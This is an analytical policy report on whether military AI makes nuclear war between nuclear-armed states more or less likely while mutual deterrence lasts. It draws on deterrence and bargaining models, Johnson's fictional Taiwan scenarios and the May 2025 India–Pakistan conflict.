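# Does AI-enhanced conflict make nuclear war more or less likely while mutual deterrence lasts?

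## What mutual deterrence is and how a nuclear war could still start

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states can make that threat: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States own around 83 per cent of those stockpiles. No two of the nine states have ever fought a nuclear war, and the usual explanation is that each expected the other to retaliate.

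Their armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, plan operations and steer drones, mostly in conventional war (war without nuclear weapons). It is an open question whether this use of AI makes nuclear war more or less likely while both sides can still retaliate. The answer depends first on how much deterrence guarantees.

### How retaliation deters

A first strike is the nuclear attack that starts a nuclear war, and a second strike is the attacked state's nuclear retaliation. Mutual deterrence exists between two nuclear-armed states when each can still devastate the other after absorbing a first strike, and both know it.

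Mutual deterrence depends on the nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 400 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them. The remaining 20 are enough to strike 20 cities, so the attacker has gained very little. President Donald Trump gave a lower number in November 2026, when he told Fox News, "You only need about ten" (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). A counterforce attack targets the other side's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. Survivable forces can withstand such an attack and still deliver a second strike. The standard examples are submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers.

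Mutual deterrence depends as much on what each side believes about the forces as on the forces themselves. An enemy who wrongly believes it can destroy a survivable force may try, and a government that wrongly believes its own force is vulnerable may fire early to avoid losing it. Either mistake weakens crisis stability, which is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first during a crisis.

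The pressure to strike first depends on how likely an enemy attack seems and how much damage a first strike would prevent. Suppose a government puts the chance that the other side is about to attack at *q*. If it waits, it suffers damage *D* if the attack comes and none if it doesn't. If it strikes first, it destroys some of the enemy's weapons and suffers a smaller damage *d* from the rest. Striking first looks better only when *d* is less than *q* × *D*, which means *q* must be greater than *d*/*D*. Under mutual deterrence, the two damages are nearly equal because the country is ruined either way. If *d* is 95 per cent of *D*, the government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack for a first strike to make sense. If *d* falls to 30 per cent of *D*, it would only have to be more than 30 per cent sure.

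Real governments don't reason this coolly, and starting a nuclear war has consequences that no damage figure captures. Still, the calculation separates two things that technology can change. Better counterforce weapons lower *d*/*D*. Better information can raise or lower *q*, and so can worse information.

### Two readings of "continued mutual deterrence"

"Continued mutual deterrence" can mean that both sides keep the ability to retaliate, or that deterrence "holds", so neither side ever uses nuclear weapons. People often slip from one meaning to the other.

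On the second reading, deterrence holds by definition, so the risk of nuclear war is zero and AI cannot raise it. The question is then whether the first condition is enough to keep the second one true.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out the standard idea of stability, in which two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike pre-emptively, even in the middle of a crisis. Even when deterrence is stable in this sense, one side could still choose war because it sees a challenge to its core interests and no other recourse. Real rivalries can also lead to war in other ways.

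The first reading would also no longer apply if AI let one side find and destroy nearly all of the other's weapons, because mutual deterrence would then be over. Whether that is likely is a separate dispute, but long before then, a state can begin to doubt that its forces would survive an attack.

### Four routes to nuclear war under assured retaliation

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, divides escalation into the usual categories of deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. This report splits deliberate escalation in two because it covers rather different motives, the wish to stop a losing war and the fear of an incoming attack. A state can escalate in any of these four ways while both sides' retaliatory forces are intact.

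The first way a nuclear war could start is through deliberate limited use. A state that is losing a conventional war might fire one or a few nuclear weapons to halt an offensive or frighten the enemy into a settlement. Using even one on a battlefield crosses the nuclear threshold, the point at which a conventional conflict becomes nuclear. Assured retaliation does not rule this out, because a victim that retaliates with its full arsenal invites its own destruction. The state that fires first is betting that the victim will respond with a limited strike or stop fighting. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Russia and the United States reserve the option to use nuclear weapons first in a broad range of circumstances, while China declares that it would use them only in response to a nuclear attack.

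In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" that stand a chance of managing escalation. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes him as evidence that nuclear-armed states are putting their effort into deterrence rather than cooperation. The argument for such options is that the threat of a small reply is believable and so deters a small attack, while a threat that amounts to national suicide might not. But nobody knows whether a nuclear exchange would stay small once it began.

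A government that concludes a nuclear attack is imminent may decide to pre-empt it, seeing a strike on the enemy's nuclear weapons as its best remaining option. The same comparison of *q* with *d*/*D* applies, and a leader may get either number wrong even if both arsenals could survive a first strike. The leader may misjudge *q* by wrongly believing that an attack is imminent, or *d*/*D* by wrongly believing that going first would spare half the country. Fear of an attack can also grow on both sides, because each side's precautions (dispersing launchers, sending submarines to sea) look to the other like preparations for one.

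Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately takes a conventional military action without knowing that it crosses the other side's threshold for escalating. It can lead to nuclear war even if no one wants one. The main mechanism is entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, command links, bases or missiles. Russia's Iskander system, for instance, launches short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. An opponent that destroys Iskander launchers to weaken a conventional barrage may unintentionally destroy part of Russia's nuclear force.

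During the short conflict of May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI judges likely to have nuclear-related roles. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, and the fighting ended without nuclear use. Daryl Kimball's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), written for the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, cites the same strikes as a case of autonomous, AI-targeted weapons hitting nuclear infrastructure. SIPRI describes the bases' nuclear role only as likely and makes no claim about AI.

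The last route to nuclear war is an accident or false alarm, such as a malfunction, an unauthorised act or a radar track mistaken for a missile. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely showed an incoming American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That may overstate Petrov's role, since his superiors would still have had to act on his report, but they would have had only minutes. The danger is greatest where a state plans to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. Chernavskikh and Palayer identify Russia and the United States as the states with this posture. Those two hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that SIPRI counts as on high alert.

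These routes can combine. An officer would probably doubt a false alarm in peacetime, but the same alarm in the third week of a war, with *q* already high, could lead a government to launch what it believes is a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike.

### What makes a conflict AI-enhanced

AI-enhanced conflict is fighting in which AI does much of the sensing, target selection, planning, cyber work or control of weapons, whether or not it involves nuclear systems. The definition is broad because three of the four routes above usually start in a conventional war, where AI is already used.

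Armed forces now routinely use AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons, drone swarms and cyber operations, according to the summary of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook (SIPRI, 2026). The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

| Use | What the AI does | Status in late 2026 |
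|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sorts images, signals and radar or sonar tracks | In service, including for US intelligence analysis on Iran |
| Targeting | Identifies and ranks things to strike | Routine in current wars |
| Decision support | Summarises a situation, predicts what comes next or recommends an action to a human who decides | In service for US operational planning |
| Autonomous weapons | Navigate, coordinate or attack with little or no operator control | Routine in current wars |
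| Cyber | Finds weaknesses in networks, attacks or defends them | Cyber operations are routine; how much of the work AI does is unclear |
| Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) | Helps to detect an attack, or to protect and carry a launch order | Early; cybersecurity is the known US example |

Accounts differ on the bottom row. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on them continues. Their account is more specific, but it covers only one country, and the most secretive part of that country's forces. Horowitz considers the integration of AI into nuclear systems too recent to assess empirically. So while there is direct evidence about AI in conventional war, most claims about AI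 in NC3 rest on reasoning, analogy and older incidents like Petrov's.

Militaries can still use AI-enabled conventional weapons against nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Ukraine has several times used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. They add that Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft in the "aerospace attacks" that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

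### Arms control in 2026

AI is arriving when nuclear arms treaties have largely ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and its expiry left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump rejected the offer, according to Kimball in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that includes China.

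New START also provided for on-site inspections, which gave each side some of the knowledge that mutual deterrence requires. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. But on the day the treaty lapsed, the United States and Russia agreed to reopen a high-level military communication channel that had been shut since 2021.

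China has never accepted limits on its arsenal, which is growing. SIPRI puts it at about 620 warheads, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600. These estimates aren't fully independent, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda also wrote SIPRI's chapter on nuclear forces. The Pentagon put the total in the low 600s through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) contrasts that forecast with SIPRI's estimate that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. China would have to add about 95 a year to get from 620 to 1,000 in the four years to January 2030.

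Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that since the 1960s the size and shape of China's nuclear force have followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is. Many in Washington instead see the build-up as a sprint toward parity with the United States. Chernavskikh and Palayer think one motive is probably worry that advanced American conventional weapons could disable China's deterrent. If they are right, the build-up partly repairs mutual deterrence, however threatening it looks from outside. It could also make China less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems, since Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take such risks when they have more confidence in their second-strike forces.

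Diplomacy has produced little. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators had already cut the first draft's wording on human control over nuclear weapons and on the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces. On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but announced no steps toward limits. Kimball writes that, as of December 2026, no arms-control negotiations are under way in any format.

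### Splitting the risk into parts

Arguments about AI and nuclear war often talk past each other because one side has the number of wars in mind and the other the danger within each war. A rough formula keeps them apart:

yearly risk ≈ (conflicts between nuclear-armed states per year) × (chance that one of them goes nuclear) + (risk outside any such conflict)

With invented values again, suppose a conflict occurs every two years, each has a 1 in 100 chance of going nuclear, and everything else adds a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.6 per cent a year. If AI doubled the number of conflicts and halved the chance of each going nuclear, the total would stay the same. If it doubled the number but cut that chance by only a quarter, the total would rise to 0.85 per cent, even though each conflict had become safer.

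According to the stability–instability paradox, safety from all-out nuclear war makes smaller wars between nuclear-armed states more likely. Cheap drones that put no pilots at risk might strengthen this effect, and better surveillance might weaken it by making surprise harder. The chance that a conflict goes nuclear depends on the speed of conventional war, the time leaders have to decide, entanglement, the vulnerability of retaliatory forces and the quality of the advice that machines give. The risk of nuclear war starting outside a conflict comes mostly from peacetime false alarms and unauthorised launches. Automated launch and AI in early warning affect that risk, though they also matter in a crisis. Agreements between rivals could lower the number of conflicts or either of these nuclear risks.

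The first two factors in the formula are not independent. If AI mainly adds small clashes, such as one side shooting down the other's drone over a disputed border, the average chance of nuclear use per conflict falls even though no conflict has become less dangerous. The two factors are therefore informative only when multiplied together.

There is very little data on the first factor. SIPRI counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before, but only the one between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed states on both sides. Russia's war in Ukraine would also count if it drew in NATO's nuclear powers. A nuclear attack on Ukraine itself would be a different kind of catastrophe. Mutual deterrence does not cover it, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

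## Whether AI makes conflicts below the nuclear threshold more common

Mutual deterrence may itself encourage small wars between nuclear-armed states. Strategists worried about this long before weapons used AI.

### The stability–instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in a 1965 essay that stable mutual deterrence makes smaller conflicts more likely, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Neither of two rivals expects the other to start an all-out nuclear war over anything less than survival, so each can start a smaller conflict with less fear that it will escalate. Snyder thought states would become less inhibited about limited use of nuclear weapons as well as about conventional war.

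Robert Jervis, another political scientist, accepted the logic in the 1980s but thought it weaker in practice, because leaders never have full information or full control once fighting starts. Snyder's logic and Jervis's doubt lead to two different versions of the paradox. Johnson (2024) distinguishes them in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, using Christopher Watterson's terms.

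In the "red-line model", mutual deterrence sets a firm limit on violence. Both sides fear nuclear war too much to cross it, so a small war carries a negligible risk of becoming nuclear. In the "brinkmanship model", there is no such limit, and every small war carries some risk of nuclear war that neither side can remove. This model comes from Thomas Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. Because nuclear war would be national suicide, a leader can't credibly threaten to start one over a border district, but can credibly take a step that makes events harder to control. Both sides then share the danger, which puts pressure on the opponent to give way.

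Leaders who believe that deterrence reliably keeps small wars from going nuclear will start more of them, whether or not that belief is correct. Leaders who believe that small wars expose both sides to a risk of nuclear escalation will mostly start fewer, although some may start one because the risk gives them leverage. How dangerous these wars are depends on the actual risk of escalation, so the worst combination is a widespread belief that small wars cannot go nuclear when in fact they can.

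Some statistical evidence supports the paradox. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) tested it on a new dataset of nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of nuclear stability are associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. It is harder to establish that nuclear stability causes the conflict. Johnson cites work by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller on the possibility that violent rivalries lead states to acquire nuclear weapons, and an objection by Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith that most of the case studies cover only two rivalries, the American–Soviet and the Indian–Pakistani.

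### Johnson's two Taiwan scenarios

Johnson argues that the ceiling on escalation is illusory, and more so when both sides fight with AI. He gives three reasons: AI-enabled weapons cut the time for deliberation, they add confusion to operations that are already fast and complex, and human-machine teams can misread a situation or have accidents in new ways. Since no two nuclear powers have fought an AI-enabled war, he illustrates the argument with two fictional conflicts over Taiwan.

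One of them is a "flash war" in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. An American decision-support system detects Chinese military movements and recommends a show of force, so Washington sends a bomber through the Taiwan Strait. A similar Chinese system detects a surge in American military communications, raises its estimate of the likelihood of an American attack and recommends a conventional strike on bases such as Guam. Chinese leaders approve the strike. Eighty-five minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and the exchange that follows kills millions.

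In the other story, China has invaded Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its controllers and cripples an American aircraft carrier. An American bomber retaliates against the naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China takes this as an attack on its deterrent and detonates a nuclear weapon at high altitude off Hawaii as a warning.

Stories like these can show that a series of plausible decisions could end in nuclear use that nobody wanted. They can also expose an assumption, in this case that each side knows the other's limits. They can't show how likely the sequence is, because the author chose every step. In the flash war, leaders on both sides accept a machine's advice within minutes and nobody calls the other capital. If one Chinese general had asked for an hour to check, the story might have ended in a diplomatic protest.

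Johnson concedes much of this, saying that his scenarios illustrate rather than predict and that such fiction relies on unfalsifiable hypotheses. Yet he also concludes that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model, which is too strong a claim because he wrote that model's mechanisms into them. His three reasons are the serious part of his case, but they concern the danger within each conflict, and leaders who came to agree with him would probably start fewer conflicts.

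### Are AI-enhanced conflicts easier to start?

The argument that AI will bring more small wars has five premises, which different writers defend separately:

1. Uncrewed weapons put fewer of a state's own soldiers at risk.
2. Drones and cyber tools make an attack cheap.
3. Some of these attacks are deniable.
4. AI leads governments to expect a quick win.
5. Governments start more conflicts when starting one looks safe, cheap, deniable and promising.

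The first premise is true but incomplete, because states also respond less forcefully when the aircraft they lose has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He probably wouldn't have said this if a pilot had died. Uncrewed weapons may therefore produce more incidents while making each one less likely to escalate. Some of those incidents would also replace riskier ones, when a state sends a drone where it would once have sent a crewed aircraft.

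Low costs help the defender too. A state can buy jammers, guns and small interceptors in bulk, and AI can help tell incoming drones from decoys. If the defence stops nearly everything, a cheap attack achieves little. But this requires a defence to be in place, and a remote border post or a merchant ship probably won't have one.

The third premise covers cyberattacks and "grey-zone" action, meaning coercion that stays below open warfare, such as cutting an undersea cable or swarming a disputed reef with fishing boats. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that AI lowers the skill, money and time needed to create a serious threat. They add that only the expectation of being caught deters an aggressor, so deterrence weakens if victims can no longer identify attackers with confidence. But better surveillance can make attackers easier to identify,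 because AI can match a drone's wreckage, its radio traffic and satellite images of its launch site much faster than a team of analysts can. Deniability also protects an attacker only if the victim insists on proof, and governments that border a long-standing enemy often don't.

Of the five, the belief in a quick win worries strategists most, because it can start a war even if it is false. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, warns that governments that wrongly believe their AI-enabled systems are superior could become more confident about using them. She also thinks that states that fall behind in AI may lean toward early nuclear use to compensate. Rivals can copy a drone within months, which partly supports the usual reply that they will copy any advantage before it's worth much. But Perry World House argues that military advantage comes mostly from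 working a technology into training, doctrine and routine, which is slow. A government could therefore have a real lead for several years, or could own the hardware and wrongly think it had a lead.

A war starts only if the two sides fail to reach a settlement. The last premise leaves this out and covers only what one side expects to lose and hopes to gain by fighting.

### War as failed bargaining

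In a well-known 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon reasoned that because war is costly for both sides, there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. To explain a war, one has to explain why they didn't reach such a settlement.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 points to each. Both agree that state A would have a 55 per cent chance of winning a war, and that each would lose 20 points from the fighting itself, whoever wins. Fighting is worth an average of 55 − 20 = 35 points to A, so A will accept any deal that gives it at least 35. Fighting is worth an average of 45 − 20 = 25 points to state B, so B will accept any deal that leaves it at least 25, which means letting A have up to 75. Both states are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 35 and 75 points than with war.

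Fearon's main explanations for failure are that states have private information about their strength which they have reasons to hide or exaggerate, and that they can't always trust each other to keep a deal. Take private information first. If A thinks its chance of winning is 70 per cent and B thinks A's chance is 40 per cent, A demands at least 50 and B will concede at most 60. A deal is still possible. Now let cheap uncrewed weapons halve the costs of war to 10 points each. A demands at least 60, B concedes at most 50, and no deal exists. In general, a deal exists only if

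(A's estimate of its own chance) − (B's estimate of A's chance) ≤ (A's cost) + (B's cost)

with all four measured in points.

The premises about soldiers, cheapness and deniability are all claims that AI shrinks the right-hand side. The belief in a quick win adds to the left-hand side. But AI can also shrink the left-hand side. If better intelligence moved the two estimates to 60 and 45 per cent, A would demand at least 50 and B would concede up to 55, so a deal would be possible again even with the smaller right-hand side.

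AI could make rivals' estimates of each other's strength more or less accurate, depending on what they need to know. Satellites with automatic image analysis can count tanks, ships and launchers, which should narrow disagreement. But satellites can't show how good the software is that steers a swarm or jams a radar. A state can't easily prove that it has a good cyber weapon either, because showing it lets the enemy repair the flaw it exploits. So as military strength comes to depend more on software and less on hardware, rivals may judge each other's strength less accurately even while seeing each other's forces more clearly.

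A state that expects its rival to pull far ahead in military AI may also prefer to fight now, because it cannot trust the rival to keep an agreement after becoming stronger. Slow adoption eases this pressure by leaving time to catch up.

For nuclear-armed states, the costs in the formula also include the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the damage it would do. This expected damage can far exceed the losses of drones or even soldiers. A 1 per cent chance of a war that destroys 2,000 points of value adds 20 points to the costs, as much as the whole conventional war in the example. If leaders believe that a conflict cannot cross the nuclear threshold, they count the expected damage as zero, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks.

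### More force, more risk

Leaders choose how hard to fight as well as whether to fight. In older accounts of brinkmanship, the balance of military strength hardly mattered, and the side willing to run the greater risk won. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) modifies the model so that using more force makes a state more likely to win but also makes the fight more likely to get out of control. One of its main results is that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the stronger resolve. A determined defender is less likely to back down as the danger grows, so extra force creates more danger and wins fewer concessions.

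A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why this matters for AI. It leaves out the defender's choices and all losses from conventional fighting. For the challenger, winning is worth 100 points and a nuclear war is worth minus 2,000.

| Option | Chance of winning | Nuclear risk | Value to challenger | Value if AI halves the risk | Value if AI doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
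| Border raid | 20% | 0.1% | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| Air campaign | 50% | 1% | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Ground offensive | 80% | 3% | 20 | 50 | −40 |

At the original risks, the challenger's best choice is the air campaign, which carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. If AI halves the risk of every option through better communications and tighter control, the best choice becomes the ground offensive, which carries a 1.5 per cent chance even after the halving. The challenger therefore runs a greater risk of nuclear war, although each option has become safer. Jervis compared this to giving better brakes to drivers playing Chicken, who would drive faster. The example also illustrates the paradox. In Powell's terms, a less stable strategic balance means a sharper trade-off between power and risk. The trade-off is sharpest in the last column, where the challenger settles for a raid with a 0.2 per cent risk.

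If AI makes war harder to control, this is reassuring only if leaders notice the added risk. A challenger who still believes the original risks after they have doubled will choose the air campaign and run a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. Such mistakes are likely with new military technology, because nobody has seen how it behaves in a crisis between nuclear powers.

AI could also improve one option more than the others. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that the success of conventional threats against nuclear-armed opponents depends partly on the challenger having a limited option, one that can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. It treats such options as a way to manage the same trade-off. Precise weapons might provide them. If AI raised the air campaign's chance of winning to 75 per cent in the halved-risk case, the campaign's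 value would be 65, and the challenger would prefer it to the ground offensive. The nuclear risk would then drop from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. But a government that had previously found no option worth the danger might now find one.

The length of the war matters too. In the model in Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a conventional war can end in victory for either side or in an unintended nuclear exchange, and the longer it lasts, the more chances there are for the exchange. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning, the probability of a nuclear ending is

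*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *n* measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents and *α* how fast wars end by conventional means. With *n* at 0.04 and *α* at 1, an even war has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, this falls to about 0.36 per cent, because the war is over sooner.

That complicates the reassuring reply about imitation. If rivals copy each other's AI quickly, neither can count on a quick win, which should discourage war. But any war that does break out will be more even, and so longer and more dangerous. If one side's advantage goes uncopied, war should be more likely, but shorter and less dangerous. Schram also notes that *n* is higher where launch decisions are more automated or the fighting is close to critical nuclear infrastructure, and he leaves the possibility that rapid decision-making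 raises the risk to later research. That omission matters a lot for AI, because AI that shortens a war may also leave less time to think during it.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The closest thing to a test is the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed it day by day in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). He warned that false claims on both sides, including fabricated media, made the record unusually unreliable.

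On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India used cruise missiles, artillery and drone-delivered munitions to strike nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure. It did not attack Pakistani military targets. Pakistan then seems to have shot down several Indian aircraft. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended there, with each side able to claim a success.

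Instead, Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones at western and northern India over the next two nights. India replied with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones aimed at air-defence radars. On the night of 9–10 May, Pakistan added short-range ballistic missiles and larger attack drones, while India struck at least eleven sites, most of them air bases. One was Nur Khan, where the blasts woke residents of nearby Islamabad. A ceasefire followed on the afternoon of 10 May.

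The conflict was the first in which either country used drones to do real damage to the other. AI played a much smaller part than drones did. The Harpy can find and dive on a radar's emissions without an operator choosing the target, but engineers built that ability decades ago. Cruise missiles fly to targets that people have selected. According to Indian press reports that Clary cites, many of Pakistan's drones were basic models that may have served to clutter radar screens. Kimball describes the strikes as the work of autonomous, AI-targeted weapons, which is much more than this evidence supports. The conflict is better evidence about cheap uncrewed weapons than about decisions made by machines.

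Technology did not start the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India had already answered attacks in Kashmir with military operations in 2016 and 2019, before either side had its 2025 arsenal, and most observers expected it to do so again. Outside governments largely accepted India's accusation against Pakistan although India had released little evidence, so being able to deny involvement did not protect Pakistan, whatever its actual role.

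Drones seem to have mattered more once the fighting was under way. They gave both governments an option between firing artillery and sending in pilots, and after 7 May neither side's crewed aircraft are known to have entered the other's airspace. That fits the hopeful view that drones replace riskier action. But drones also kept the exchange going on days when it might have stopped. Pakistan publicly denied launching its first wave of drones, so when India retaliated in what it called "the same domain, with the same intensity", the Pakistani public saw the retaliation as a new attack.

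Strong defences had a mixed effect as well. India stopped most of the drones with little damage, which is consistent with the reply to the cheapness premise. Yet the drone attacks still helped to provoke India's strikes of 10 May, the largest escalation of the conflict. An Indian air marshal explained the strikes as an answer to "relentless attacks" by drones, and said India had decided to hit where it would hurt.

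According to the Stimson Center account, overt nuclear signalling was lower than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan. On the morning of 10 May there were reports that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied this within hours. American officials were already alarmed. Vice President J.D. Vance had said on 8 May that the conflict was "none of our business", but he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, after receiving new intelligence.

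The content of the intelligence is uncertain. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) cites a report that it concerned an Indian launch of a BrahMos cruise missile. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since debris suggests that India had already used the BrahMos on the first day. Clary raises the possibility that Washington had seen a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, but has no direct evidence.

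Telephone calls stopped the fighting. On 10 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to both sides, and at 8.45 in the morning, Pakistani time, Pakistan's director-general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting. They spoke four hours later and agreed the ceasefire in a second call at three o'clock. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025) notes that the two sides broke it within hours, before it settled into an uneasy truce. The four-hour delay did no lasting harm here, but in a war as fast as the one in Johnson's scenario, the call would have come far too late.

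McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, and concludes that the May 2025 crisis mostly fits the stability–instability paradox. She uses a scheme by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald that sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. Both governments thought the incentives were weak and that they could control escalation well, so they took greater conventional risks. Most of the escalation was deliberate. She adds that many Pakistani experts reject the paradox as a description of their region, because Pakistan's nuclear policy aims to deter large conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones.

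The two countries drew opposite lessons. Indian officials believe they proved there is room for conventional strikes under Pakistan's nuclear threat, and Modi called such strikes the "new normal". Pakistan's government says its counterattack showed there is no such room. In Fearon's terms, the fighting should have brought the two countries' estimates of their relative strength closer together, but it may have pushed them further apart. One of McClafferty's interviewees called the mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis. Clary expects future crises to become more severe, although he thinks the costs will encourage some caution in the near term.

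This evidence doesn't settle whether such conflicts will reliably stay below the nuclear threshold. Both sides stayed below it in May 2025, as the red-line model predicts, but even if the chance of nuclear use in such a conflict were 1 in 100, about 99 out of 100 would end the same way. One conflict also can't show whether they are becoming more common. Clary counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear-armed states: the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969, the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999, and the May 2025 conflict.

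### Wars with nuclear weapons on one side only

Nuclear-armed states have fought most of their recent wars against non-nuclear opponents. Examples include Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The paradox doesn't explain these wars, because it applies only under mutual deterrence.

The case that AI encourages war may be stronger below the nuclear threshold, where an attacker doesn't expect a nuclear reply and so gives more weight to the ordinary losses of war. But a technical lead doesn't guarantee a political result. The United States used AI in its attacks on Iran, yet Perry World House observes that they have so far neither destroyed Iran's nuclear programme nor made Tehran negotiate it away. Drones have also helped Ukraine, the weaker state, deny nuclear-armed Russia a quick win. If other governments learn from this, cheap weapons could discourage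 some invasions.

More wars of this kind would not necessarily lead to more conflicts between nuclear-armed states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI led to one extra war of this kind every two years, and that 1 in 50 of them drew in a nuclear-armed state on the other side. That would add one conflict between nuclear powers per century. The added conflict would probably be riskier than the average conflict between nuclear powers, because a government that joins a war against a nuclear-armed state has usually decided that the stakes are very high, and the fighting would already have started.

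A war over Taiwan could follow this course. China has nuclear weapons and Taiwan has none, so an attack that involved only the two of them would count as one-sided. In both of Johnson's scenarios, American forces are involved before any nuclear weapon goes off. Whether AI makes such a war more likely depends partly on whether Chinese leaders think they could win before the United States decided how to respond.

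## Whether AI shortens or lengthens the time to decide on a nuclear launch

The less time leaders have to check a warning of nuclear attack, the more likely they are to act on a false one. AI could give them more time by analysing the warning faster, or it could lead them to decide even sooner. How much difference it can make depends on how long each step takes between an enemy launch and the reply.

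### From detection to launch

Official timings are secret, but Bruce Blair, a scholar and former missile launch officer, published a reconstruction in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). It assumes that Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States.

Within a minute, an American satellite detects the heat of the rocket exhaust. It alerts warning teams at Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. By minute 4, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach to an emergency conference. At about minute 9, the head of Strategic Command takes a minute to describe the threat, the possible replies and the likely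 deaths in Russia, and recommends a reply.

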